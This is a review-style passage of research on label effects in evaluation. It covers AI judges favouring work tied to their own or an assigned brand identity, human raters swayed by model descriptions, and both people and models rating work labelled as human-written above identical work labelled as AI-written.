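|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 90% | 12% |

In three of the four cases, the preference reversed to favour the assigned name. In the fourth, Gemini's preference for its true name almost disappeared. The models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when the prompt told them they were Kingo, so the assigned identity had an effect even without a reputation.

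The preference extended to the company behind the assigned name. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of choices when it was assigned ChatGPT's identity and in 10% when it was assigned the rival's identity. Preferences between company leaders changed less. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, though by a smaller margin as ChatGPT.

Lehr and colleagues also asked the judges to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, because word associations need not affect practical judgments. The descriptions differed in which AI model the candidate praised or the product used. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the judges gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. The effects were often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but some were larger. GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered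 medical chatbot 0.15 points above that of a Gemini-powered one when its assigned identity was ChatGPT, and rated the Gemini-powered chatbot 0.55 points higher when its assigned identity was Gemini.

Reputation cannot justify that change. A judge may have reasons to think that GPT makes a safer chatbot than Gemini, but the judge's own name is not evidence about which is safer. Reputation still seems to have played some part, because Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a Claude-powered chatbot 0.14 points above a Gemini-powered one even when judging under its true identity. The gap grew to 0.38 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash was told in the prompt that it was Claude.

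Lehr and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. The first was that merely mentioning a name makes it more attractive, but "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT as "You are ChatGPT". The second was that the models were playing a role. Asking them to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect, which the researchers take as evidence against role-play. That evidence is less convincing, because a model could stay in the role and ignore the request. The distinction matters little for an evaluator, because the ratings change in either case.

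### Why the results differ

Putting the score changes on a common scale removes some of the disagreement about size:

| Study | Work | Label | Change in score, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saraf and colleagues | AI-written blog posts | Brand name | Up to 12% |
| Popov | Human-written and AI-written texts | Brand or person's name | Typically 1–2% |
| Chae and colleagues | Sets of story ingredients | Own or another's | 7% on average |
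| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | Own or another's | 2% on average |

The 12% is a maximum, while the other figures are typical values or averages. Popov's largest gap on a single text, 0.85 points, was 8.5% of the scale. The self-label had much less effect on research proposals than on story ingredients. This fits the weighted estimate, in which a label has more influence when the work gives the judge less information, although the two tasks differed in other ways.

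Labels can change a judge's choices much more than its scores. Suppose a judge scores two texts on a 10-point scale, and the gap between the scores varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without labels, the judge prefers each text half the time. If one label adds 0.2 points to the first text and another takes 0.2 from the second, the average gap becomes 0.4, and the judge prefers the first text 91% of the time. Each label shifts a score by only 2% of the scale, but together they make the judge choose the first text 41 percentage points more often. If the gap had a standard deviation of 2, the same labels would increase that rate by only 8 percentage points.

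This could explain why Saraf and colleagues found large swings in votes but modest changes in ratings. Tapwal and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they gave five judges two summaries by the same language model but labelled one as the work of an older kind of machine-learning system. Compared with blind judging, the labels moved 29% to 51% of the probability toward the ranking that put the summary labelled as a language model's first, and almost none toward a tie or the opposite ranking.

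The wording of the label also matters. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, but "Claude" does so only if the judge has its own name available, and Lehr and colleagues showed that some models did not. This may be why Gemini could mark down work labelled with its own name in the blog experiment, while every judge preferred work with the self-label in the story experiment. The explanation is weaker for the small own-brand effects in Popov's studies, where the newer judges may recognize their names more reliably.

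Even telling a model directly that it wrote the work may not have the same effect as real authorship. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models were most lenient toward actions they had just generated, and less lenient toward actions by others that the prompt presented as the model's own.

Whether a study finds self-preference without labels may depend on the kind of work being judged. Chae and colleagues found no clear sign of it when judges evaluated sets of ready-made sentences, which could not reflect a judge's own prose habits. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight AI judges rank eight AI-written answers to each of 620 questions from doctors, and found self-preference in all eight. Without names, a judge placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

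On 200 of these questions, the researchers also showed the models' true names, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Self-preference here is the average rank that the other judges give an answer minus the rank that its own model gives it. If Claude's name raised an answer by one place with every judge, both numbers would change equally and the difference would stay the same. Names could therefore have affected the rankings with little change in self-preference, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the large label effects in the blog experiment.

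The subject of the text may matter too, but the evidence is weak. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven judges score answers to 58 questions with the answering model's name hidden or shown. They report negligible effects on factual questions and larger ones on political questions, including a shift of 7 points from one judge on questions about the computer-chip trade. But they tested many small groups of questions. The shift was statistically significant for 1 of 18 pairings of judge and answering model across the full set of factual questions, and for 2 of 18 across the subjective questions. Chance alone would produce about one in each set. The direction of the shifts is also in doubt, because the paper's formula has the opposite sign from its description of the results.

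Studies that use only a few texts can disagree even when their judges are similar. If Popov had used only the exam answer, Sonnet would have seemed to favour its own brand by 0.75 points, but with only the book extract, it would have seemed to penalise its brand by 0.56 points. Saraf and colleagues used ten titles, which averages out some but not all of this variation.

The judges in the blog experiment were also more than a year older than Popov's. Newer models may react less to brand names, but this comparison cannot show that because the texts, labels and tasks differed too. A fair test would give both generations the same labelled texts.

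### Do judges share a ranking of prestigious models?

In the blog experiment, all three judges favoured the name Claude and marked down the name Gemini. This is consistent with AI judges having all learned the same view of which models are best, in which case a famous name would help with every judge.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to guess which of them had written a text. The models did no better than chance, and most never named themselves. On texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often linked high-quality text with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini, which they treated as the top tier.

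The models' guesses about authorship show a shared expectation about who writes well, but the models were not grading the work. They may have named GPT and Claude partly because those names are common in their training data. A judge that attributes good writing to Claude will also not necessarily give the same text a higher score when it is labeled as Claude's.

Popov's results allow a more direct check. If all three judges valued each brand name the same way, each judge's reaction to its own brand would show that brand's place in the shared ranking. On the human-written texts, Gemini would rank first (+0.05), GPT second (−0.04) and Claude last (−0.10), the reverse of the order in the blog experiment. The three numbers should also sum to about zero, because one brand's advantage is the others' disadvantage. On the AI-written texts they sum to +0.19, mostly because Argon favoured its own name.

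Reputations could have changed between 2025 and late 2026, and four human-written texts are a small sample. But the code-review experiment in *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* also found no shared ranking among its three reviewers, although each reviewer's own order was stable. The evidence that all judges share one ranking is therefore weak. An evaluator who wants to correct for brand names would have to measure the effect separately for every judge, rather than subtract a standard bonus for each name. For a judge like Sonnet, even that correction would miss most of the effect on any single document.

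## Human raters told which model they are using

People usually know which AI model they are using, because the website or app shows its name. They write the prompts, respond to the answers and decide when to stop, so a label can change how they use the model as well as how they rate it. The content they rate may then differ between labels, although a label effect is defined for identical content. Experimenters therefore keep the model the same, vary what they tell people about it, and measure ratings, behaviour and finished work separately.

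In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 crowd workers in the United States each use one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, participants saw a web page about a model from the same family, with its name, its release year, its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with the rest of the family. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. For another third it described a better model ("oversold"), and for the rest a worse one ("undersold").

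The participants then used the chatbot for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task won $10. Both before and after the session, participants filled in two questionnaires, one about the model's usefulness and ease of use and one about its intelligence.

### Ratings before use

The average ratings before anyone had used the model were:

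| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence, both statistically significant. The paper's description of the procedure puts these questionnaires before the web page, in which case the page could not have caused the gaps. This is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper gives the opposite order and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in intelligence ratings (*p* = 0.0009).

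The gaps understate the effect of the description, because only two thirds of the oversold group read about the best model in the family and only two thirds of the undersold group read about the worst. The rest of each group read about the middle model. The gap between the groups should therefore be two thirds of the gap between the best and worst descriptions, so the full gap is about 1.0 point for intelligence and 0.4 for usefulness.

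Chance probably explains why a poor description appears in the table to lower intelligence ratings more than a good one raises them. The group with accurate descriptions read about the best, middle and worst models equally often, so its expected rating is halfway between those of the other two groups. Its actual rating was only 0.2 points above that midpoint, which is within sampling error.

Relying on the description was reasonable at this stage, because participants had not yet used the model.

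### Ratings after three tasks

After the tasks, participants who had been undersold the model rated it higher than before, and those who had been oversold it rated it lower. Ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close.

The paper does not report the groups' average ratings after use or a significance test of the remaining gap, so the size of that gap is unclear. The pattern of changes cannot show that a gap remained, because the people whose ratings the description had inflated most would have lowered them most even if the description no longer had any effect by the end.

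Comparing the groups also mixes the effect of the description with the effect of the actual model. Participants whose model was oversold had weaker models on average, because the best model in a family cannot be oversold and the worst cannot be undersold. If stronger models earned higher ratings, this difference in models caused some of the narrowing. Comparing people who used the same model under different descriptions would avoid this problem.

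A small gap after three tasks could be rational. Suppose people give the description as much weight as their experience of one task. After three tasks, the description accounts for a quarter of their estimate, so a gap of 0.67 points shrinks to about 0.17. With 54 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect a gap that small.

The description may also have changed how people worked. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together, and their acronyms were closer to the model's wording. Undersold participants more often built on the model's suggestions. But the oversold group had weaker models, so they may have kept asking for new acronyms because the suggestions were poor. The differences were small or inconsistent on the other two tasks.

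### Quality of the finished work

GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric. Using a model one tier better, from worst to middle or from middle to best, raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (*p* = 0.0006). Describing the model one step more favorably, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations (*p* = 0.28).

Quality therefore depended on the real model, and the description had no clear effect. The description may still have had a modest effect, because these figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations per step. The real model significantly affected the quality of the messages and acronyms but not the pictures, probably because the same image generator drew all the pictures.

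### What predicted the change in ratings

Morabito and colleagues compared three possible predictors of how much a participant's ratings changed. After each task, participants said whether the model had fallen short of their expectations, met them or exceeded them. They also rated their confidence in doing the task with the chatbot, before and after. The third predictor was GPT-5's score for their work. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating change increased when each predictor increased by one standard deviation:

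| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Task performance | −0.01 | 0.11 |

Expectations and confidence had statistically significant effects, but performance did not. Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's experience of using the model affects their ratings, but the quality of the output does not.

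The measures do not cleanly separate experience from output. The confidence questionnaire included statements such as "I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot", which required people to judge their own results. Asking whether a model exceeded expectations is also close to asking whether one's opinion of it has improved, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising.

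The performance scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average human score for the messages and 0.16 for the acronyms, and the human raters often disagreed with one another. Noise like this hides real relationships. Users' ratings were more closely related to their own view of how the session went than to GPT-5's scores for what they produced. Users may still have cared about quality but judged it differently than GPT-5 did.

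### Placebo and expectation effects

A placebo effect occurs when people's belief in a treatment produces a change that the treatment itself does not. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested for this effect in computer use. In the study, 28 students clicked on targets with the same mouse under three descriptions: an ordinary mouse, a mouse with predictive AI, and a mouse with AI that responded to the user's heart rate and sweat, though neither AI existed.

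Before each round, the students predicted how well they would do compared with when they used the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). They gave the ordinary mouse 3.6 on average and both AI versions 5.6. Their speed, accuracy and ratings of how demanding the task was then hardly differed between versions. In interviews, some still described the predictive version as smoother or faster.

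Usability ratings were 83 out of 100 for the ordinary mouse and for the predictive version, but 73 for the version that supposedly read body signals. One statistical test found a significant difference and another did not. The rating may also have been lower because students had to rest one hand on a fake sensor. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small placebo effect on ratings.

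Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one that von Felten and colleagues cite, people with sham AI support still believed after the task that they had performed better, but they had not. In another, participants reacted faster. Players also found games more immersive when they merely believed that AI was involved.

Klesel and Messer's *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) found that lower expectations went with lower ratings after use. Its 365 participants in the United Kingdom chose between two models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were actually GPT-4o mini. In the group that saw only the stars, 4.7% picked the three-star model. That share was 39.3% in the group that also saw an energy label, which gave the three-star model a B and the five-star model an F.

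Within the group that saw the energy label, people who picked the three-star model were less satisfied than the others, with a median rating of 5.33 against 6.00. They also rated their model's quality lower, at 5.00 against 5.33. Both groups sent about the same number of prompts, and their prompts were about the same length.

The participants chose their own model, so the lower ratings may not be the placebo effect that Klesel and Messer describe. People who care about energy use may be more critical of AI in general, and would then have rated either option lower. Assigning the models at random would have ruled this out. Even then, the stars and the energy grade would have changed together, so the experiment could not have shown which one lowered the ratings.

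### When trust and behaviour part

A label can lower trust without changing what people do. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced a chatbot to 403 US adults as either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot, then debated it for three rounds. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary or whether social media makes people stupid, and the chatbot was instructed to argue against the participant's view.

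The Chinese label lowered what the researchers call human-like trust, meaning trust in the chatbot's intentions and integrity, by 0.26 standard deviations. Trust in its competence did not change. The label had no detectable effect on persuasion either. Participants moved from an average of 25 before the debate to 36 after it, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's side.

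Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect above a chosen size. It ruled out a difference of more than about 5 points between the labels. The label could still have had a smaller effect, and 5 points is nearly half of the average shift.

The transcripts showed the same result. Another model, GPT-5.5, rated the position in each message without seeing the label. Under both labels, its ratings showed participants moving equally far toward the chatbot's side, and participants conceded points about equally often. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

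Someone who measured only trust would have had reason to expect more resistance to the Chinese chatbot, but none appeared. One possible reason is that the difference in trust, 0.26 standard deviations, may have been too small to matter. If one standard deviation of trust changes persuasion by 0.3 standard deviations, the label would change persuasion by 0.26 × 0.3, or about 0.08 standard deviations, which this experiment could not detect.

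The distrust may also have faded during the debate. Liu and colleagues measured trust only beforehand, and the labels made no significant difference to how objective participants rated the chatbot afterwards.

Trust may be only weakly related to persuasion in this setting. It predicted people's final views in only one of the four combinations of label and topic, the Chinese chatbot discussing surveillance. In that case, people with more trust in the chatbot's competence moved further toward its position, while people with more human-like trust moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that users can see a chatbot as a useful tool while doubting its intentions.

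The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, which left 181 with the American label and 222 with the Chinese one. If people forgot one label more often than the other, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label, so the comparison calls for some caution.

### Do these effects reach public leaderboards?

Morabito and colleagues argue that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their participants read a description of a named model and then rated that model on its own. This does not show that the claim holds for Arena, whose rankings count only votes in which the user compares answers from two anonymous models, with no description of either. Expectations about a particular model can affect such a vote only if the voter recognises the model's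 style.

Even for named models, "at least as much" goes beyond the evidence, because the paper does not compare how much the description and the real model each affected the final ratings. The concern applies more to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know the model's name and may have seen its advertising.

A direct test would show voters the same pairs of answers and randomly assign whether each voter sees the models' names. No published study appears to have done this with human voters. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the names visible, so that brands could influence them. No students voted with the names hidden, so the votes cannot show how much of the preference came from the brand.

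VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that an anonymous developer built after a user backlash against GPT-5. Visitors choose between the two models' answers without seeing the models' names, then learn which model they preferred. The result may surprise someone who felt sure of preferring GPT-4o, but the site doesn't collect votes with the names visible, so it can't show whether seeing them changes people's choices.

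Besides anonymous votes, Arena collects votes from a side-by-side mode in which users select two named models, and it keeps those votes for research. Comparing the two sets of votes would be informative but not decisive, because people who choose their own models may already have a favourite and may ask different questions from people who vote on anonymous pairs.

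## Work labelled as human-written or AI-written

Some labels state only whether a person or an AI produced the work. People rated work lower when it was labelled as machine-made even before language models existed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which readers preferred news articles presented as human-written to identical ones presented as computer-written, and 565 people liked the same paintings less when the label credited an AI. In another 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. Many AI judges also score work higher when it is labelled as human-made, but the size of the difference varies greatly with the task.

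### People and models judging the same passages

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, gave 556 people and 13 AI models the same literary task. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Evaluators saw both passages for a style and picked the one that matched it better. The passages had no authorship labels, true labels, or reversed labels, and each person worked under only one of these conditions.

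The table shows how often evaluators chose GPT-4's passage:

| Evaluators | No labels | GPT-4's passage labelled as AI | GPT-4's passage labelled as human | Shift between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The models as a group showed no preference between the passages without labels, but they chose GPT-4's more than twice as often when it was labelled human-written as when it was labelled AI-written. The labels shifted each of the 13 models' choices more than they shifted people's choices on average.

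Every labelled pair had one item labelled human-written and one labelled AI-written, so the models' drop from 49.4% to 29.8% could reflect a penalty for the AI label, a bonus for the human label, or both.

The labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", also contrasted a famous writer with a product. To check whether Queneau's fame mattered, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with "Human-authored" against "AI-authored", and with "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI". The models' shifts were about as large as before. Haverals and Martin did not repeat the test on people, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for Queneau.

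People may also have shifted less because some of them overlooked the labels, whereas a model processes every word of its prompt. But if a third of the participants had missed the labels, the shift among the rest would have been about 21 points, still well below the models' 34.

One of the 30 styles was a lipogram, which avoids a particular letter, in this case "e", so anyone could check whether a text followed the rule. The English translation of Queneau follows it, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time under the AI label and 64% under the human label. People chose it 39% of the time under the AI label and 18% under the human label. Each figure rests on fewer than 40 choices, so the drop among people could be chance, but nothing suggests that the human label made them more forgiving. Language models often have trouble identifying individual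 letters in words, so they may have found the rule hard to check and relied more on the label.

### Fourteen models as writers and judges

The first experiment used AI passages from GPT-4 alone, so its results might have depended on quirks of GPT-4's writing. Haverals and Martin therefore had 14 models each write a passage in all 30 styles. Each of the 14 models then compared all 420 passages with Queneau's under all three conditions, which produced 17,596 usable choices.

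The judges picked the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The 25.8-point shift between true and reversed labels did not depend on any one model. It stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points when the researchers left out each model in turn, as writer or judge. The shift for individual pairs of judge and writer ranged from −6.7 to +70 points, but each figure is based on only 30 styles.

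Every judge saw the same two passages under both labellings, so the researchers could also count how often the verdict changed. Judges switched their choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. The net shift was 25.8 points, so they must have followed the human label in about 29% of cases and gone against it in about 3%. Random changes of mind can therefore account for only a small part of the switching.

An earlier experiment found the same preference when models chose which sources to cite. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 and two smaller models 500 questions from each of two collections. Each question came with a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. On one collection, when a language model had written the useful document, GPT-4 cited it 72.2% of the time if it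 was labelled as human-written and the others as AI-written, and 64.6% of the time if the labels were reversed. The labels hardly affected the answers themselves, 74% of which were correct in both cases.

### An order of sources

Marioriyad and colleagues used more kinds of source label, with six judges that are now old. The judges compared 100 pairs of explanations that Reddit users had written and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a short reason for each choice. The table shows how far their choices between the creative texts moved toward the text labelled as human when the other was labelled as a language model's. It also shows how often their reasons mentioned the source:

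| Judge | Verdict shift rate | Reasons that mentioned the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% |

On the factual explanations, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama shifted by only 6 or 7 points. Labels may matter more for stories because their quality is a matter of taste, so a judge has less evidence to rely on.

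Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, AI, unknown. All six judges preferred human over AI, but the evidence for the rest of the order is much weaker. Only GPT-4o's results show where experts rank, and only on factual explanations. Compared with an unknown source, GPT-4o shifted 18 points toward an expert and 7 points toward an unspecified human.

The evidence that the AI label ranks above the "unknown" label comes from GPT-4o and Gemini, which shifted by 2 to 4 points, or two to four choices out of 100 pairs. The "unknown" label was also not a blind baseline. Its wording was that an unknown source had "generated" the text, while the human label used "written", so a judge could have taken the unknown source for a machine.

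### Why explanations miss the effect

The acknowledgement rate is the share of a judge's explanations that mention the label:

acknowledgement rate = explanations that mention the label / all explanations

Marioriyad and colleagues measured how often the judges' explanations mentioned the labels, averaged over both ways of assigning them. For source labels, the rate was at most 2% for every judge on both sets of texts. On the creative texts, about three of Gemma 3's 200 explanations for one pair of labels mentioned who wrote the text, although swapping the labels moved its choices by 45 points.

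Judges may mention a label that has little or no effect on their choices. When the labels gave the writers' ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% of its explanations of factual choices, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25%, and its choices did not shift. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have suspected bias from ethnicity labels and missed the effect of authorship labels.

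The prompt for the factual task told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, and to return their choice followed by a brief reason. A judge that follows these instructions will cite correctness and clarity to justify the choice it has already made, even if the label influenced it. The low rates therefore do not mean that the judges were hiding something.

Haverals and Martin used three language models to code the judges' explanations from the 14-model experiment, and compared what each judge wrote about the same two passages before and after the labels were reversed. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, that argument supported a different passage after the reversal 30% of the time. Arguments about word choice and genre switched passages about as often, while those about clarity did so only 9% of the time.

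In the science-fiction exercise, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when the labels were true and dismissed them as excessive when the labels were reversed. Either comment alone would look like ordinary criticism.

At least one argument switched sides in 96% of cases where the judge changed its choice, compared with about 1% where it did not. An auditor can therefore detect the problem more easily by swapping the labels and comparing the judge's two choices, and would learn little more from reading the explanations.

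### Agreement with political statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 opinion statements on each of 24 topics, including healthcare, pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, one at a time, from 0% to 100%. They rated each statement once without a source and once under each of nine labels, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The labels attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name.

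Without labels, each judge's average agreement with each model's statements was above 90%. This figure measures agreement with the statements, which is not quite the same as agreement among the judges. The models may have written moderate positions that almost any model would accept. Because the scores were close to the maximum, labels had more room to lower them than to raise them.

The paper's abstract says that this alignment "breaks down" once the judges see a source. The effect sizes support that description for some nationality labels on some topics, but not for the label "LLM". The table shows changes from the blind score in percentage points:

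| Judge | "An LLM", all topics | "A person from China", international politics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, because each average comes from 4,800 ratings, but none reaches one point on a 100-point scale. The label "a person" raised the scores o3-mini gave by 0.67 points, so the gap between the human and AI labels was only 0.07 points. With the other three judges, "a person" also lowered scores slightly.

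The nationality effects were much larger but varied by topic. Across all topics, crediting statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement scores by 6.18 points. The drop was concentrated in a few areas, including international politics, and was not visible on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, the same attribution raised the scores slightly.

DeepSeek's explanations suggest that this pattern arose because it gave lower ratings to statements that didn't match the views expected of a Chinese author. A general bias against Chinese authors would not easily explain the pattern. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Similarly,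 Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became an American, because the statement did not match the American healthcare system.

In these cases, the judges seem to have rated whether the opinion suited its author instead of whether they agreed with it. Large drops on a few statements can lower the average considerably. If scores fell from 85% to 0% on 29% of statements and stayed the same on the rest, the average would drop by about 25 points, as DeepSeek's did on international politics.

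The judges in these examples openly mentioned nationality, whereas those in the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues almost never mentioned authorship. Judges may be more likely to mention a label in their explanations when it changes the question they think they are answering.

### What attention to a label can show

Sun and colleagues looked for signs of a label's influence in readers' eye movements and in models' internal calculations, because explanations do not reliably show that influence.

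Sun and colleagues tracked the eyes of the 40 people who rated their trust in health answers. Participants' eyes stopped on the label more often when it said that a human had written the answer, and on the answer more often when the label said AI. The researchers take this to mean that people use the human label as a shortcut and check the text more carefully under the AI label. The higher trust ratings under the human label fit this interpretation, but people may also look at a label again because they doubt it.

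Labels can also affect how people view work in other media. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels changed how participants explored pictures of faces but did not reliably change how quickly they first looked at them.

Sun and colleagues also had eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rate health answers under both labels. All eight gave the answers higher trust ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

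To see how models process the labels, the researchers measured attention in six open models. Attention here is a technical term. As a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns weights to the tokens in its input, which determine how much information it draws from each. Sun and colleagues added up the weights on the label and on the answer at the point where the model was about to give its rating. They divided each sum by the number of tokens and compared the results:

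log ratio = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

The ratio was above zero for every model, so on average a label token received more attention than an answer token. The ratio was higher for the human label than for the AI label, which resembles the pattern in people's eye movements.

A label can have a positive ratio and still receive less attention overall than the answer. Suppose a label of 10 tokens gets 5% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens gets 50%. Each label token then gets, on average, twice as much attention as each answer token, but the answer gets ten times as much in total.

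The placebo label, "[TAG]", received more attention than the human or AI label, though it gave no information about the source. More attention therefore does not mean more trust. A label may attract attention because of its position or format, or because it is hard to interpret.

The researchers also measured how uncertain the models were. A model assigns a probability *p* to each possible rating from 1 to 5, and the entropy of these probabilities is

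−Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero when a model assigns all the probability to one rating and highest when all five ratings are equally likely. Entropy was higher under the AI label than under the human label or the placebo, which were similar. This suggests that the meaning of the AI label made the models less certain, since the placebo also added a line of text but did not have the same effect.

The label swaps show that labels affect scores. Attention might help explain how, but these measurements cannot establish that it does. They cover only the model's last layer, and earlier layers may have mixed information from the label into the answer's tokens, so a label that gets little attention in the last layer could still strongly influence the model. A label could also get a lot of attention without affecting the rating.

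A causal test has to change the model's processing. For example, researchers could leave the label in the prompt, block the model's attention to it, and see whether the label effect disappears. Sun and colleagues describe their own measurements as correlates rather than causes, and suggest related tests, such as removing or moving the label's tokens.

The origin of the preference is also uncertain. Haverals and Martin, like Sun and colleagues, suggest that models may learn it when developers train them on human preferences, because people favour work labelled as human-written. Models could also have learned it earlier, from ordinary text that criticises AI writing. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help distinguish these explanations, but neither team did this.

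### Separating the author from the label in people

An AI label can lower people's ratings even when they like the AI's text better. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested this with advice for a friend facing a break-up. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, choosing those that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. In the first experiment, each participant rated five texts, all with a human label, all with an AI label or all without a label. The average quality ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

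| Actual author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice under every label. Even when participants knew an AI had written it, they rated it above human advice labelled as human-written (3.91 against 3.64).

Festor and colleagues report no significant label effect in this experiment, but they used a strict threshold of *p* < 0.01, and the result for quality was *p* = 0.038. Both kinds of advice scored lowest under the AI label. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly, so many may not have registered the label at all. The exclusions left 268 people with the AI label but only 155 with no label, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

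In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Among the 500 people who remained after exclusions, advice labelled as human-written averaged 3.91 for quality and advice labelled as AI-written averaged 3.60, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The AI label also lowered ratings of emotional empathy, meaning how much the author seemed to share the reader's feelings, from 3.41 to 3.08. Advice actually written by GPT-4 still scored higher for quality than advice written by people, 4.05 against 3.46. The results of the two experiments are more similar than they look from the significance tests alone, and making the label more visible may have strengthened the effect.

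*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma et al., 2025) found the same two effects in an online survey of 142 people. Participants trusted health information more when a language model had written it, and also when the label credited a human professional. The paper's lab study of 40 people appears to use the same participants as the eye-tracking experiment in *Label Effects*, so only the survey adds independent evidence.

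Short fiction gave a less clear result. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 Americans each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to no one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 without an author. None of the differences was significant.

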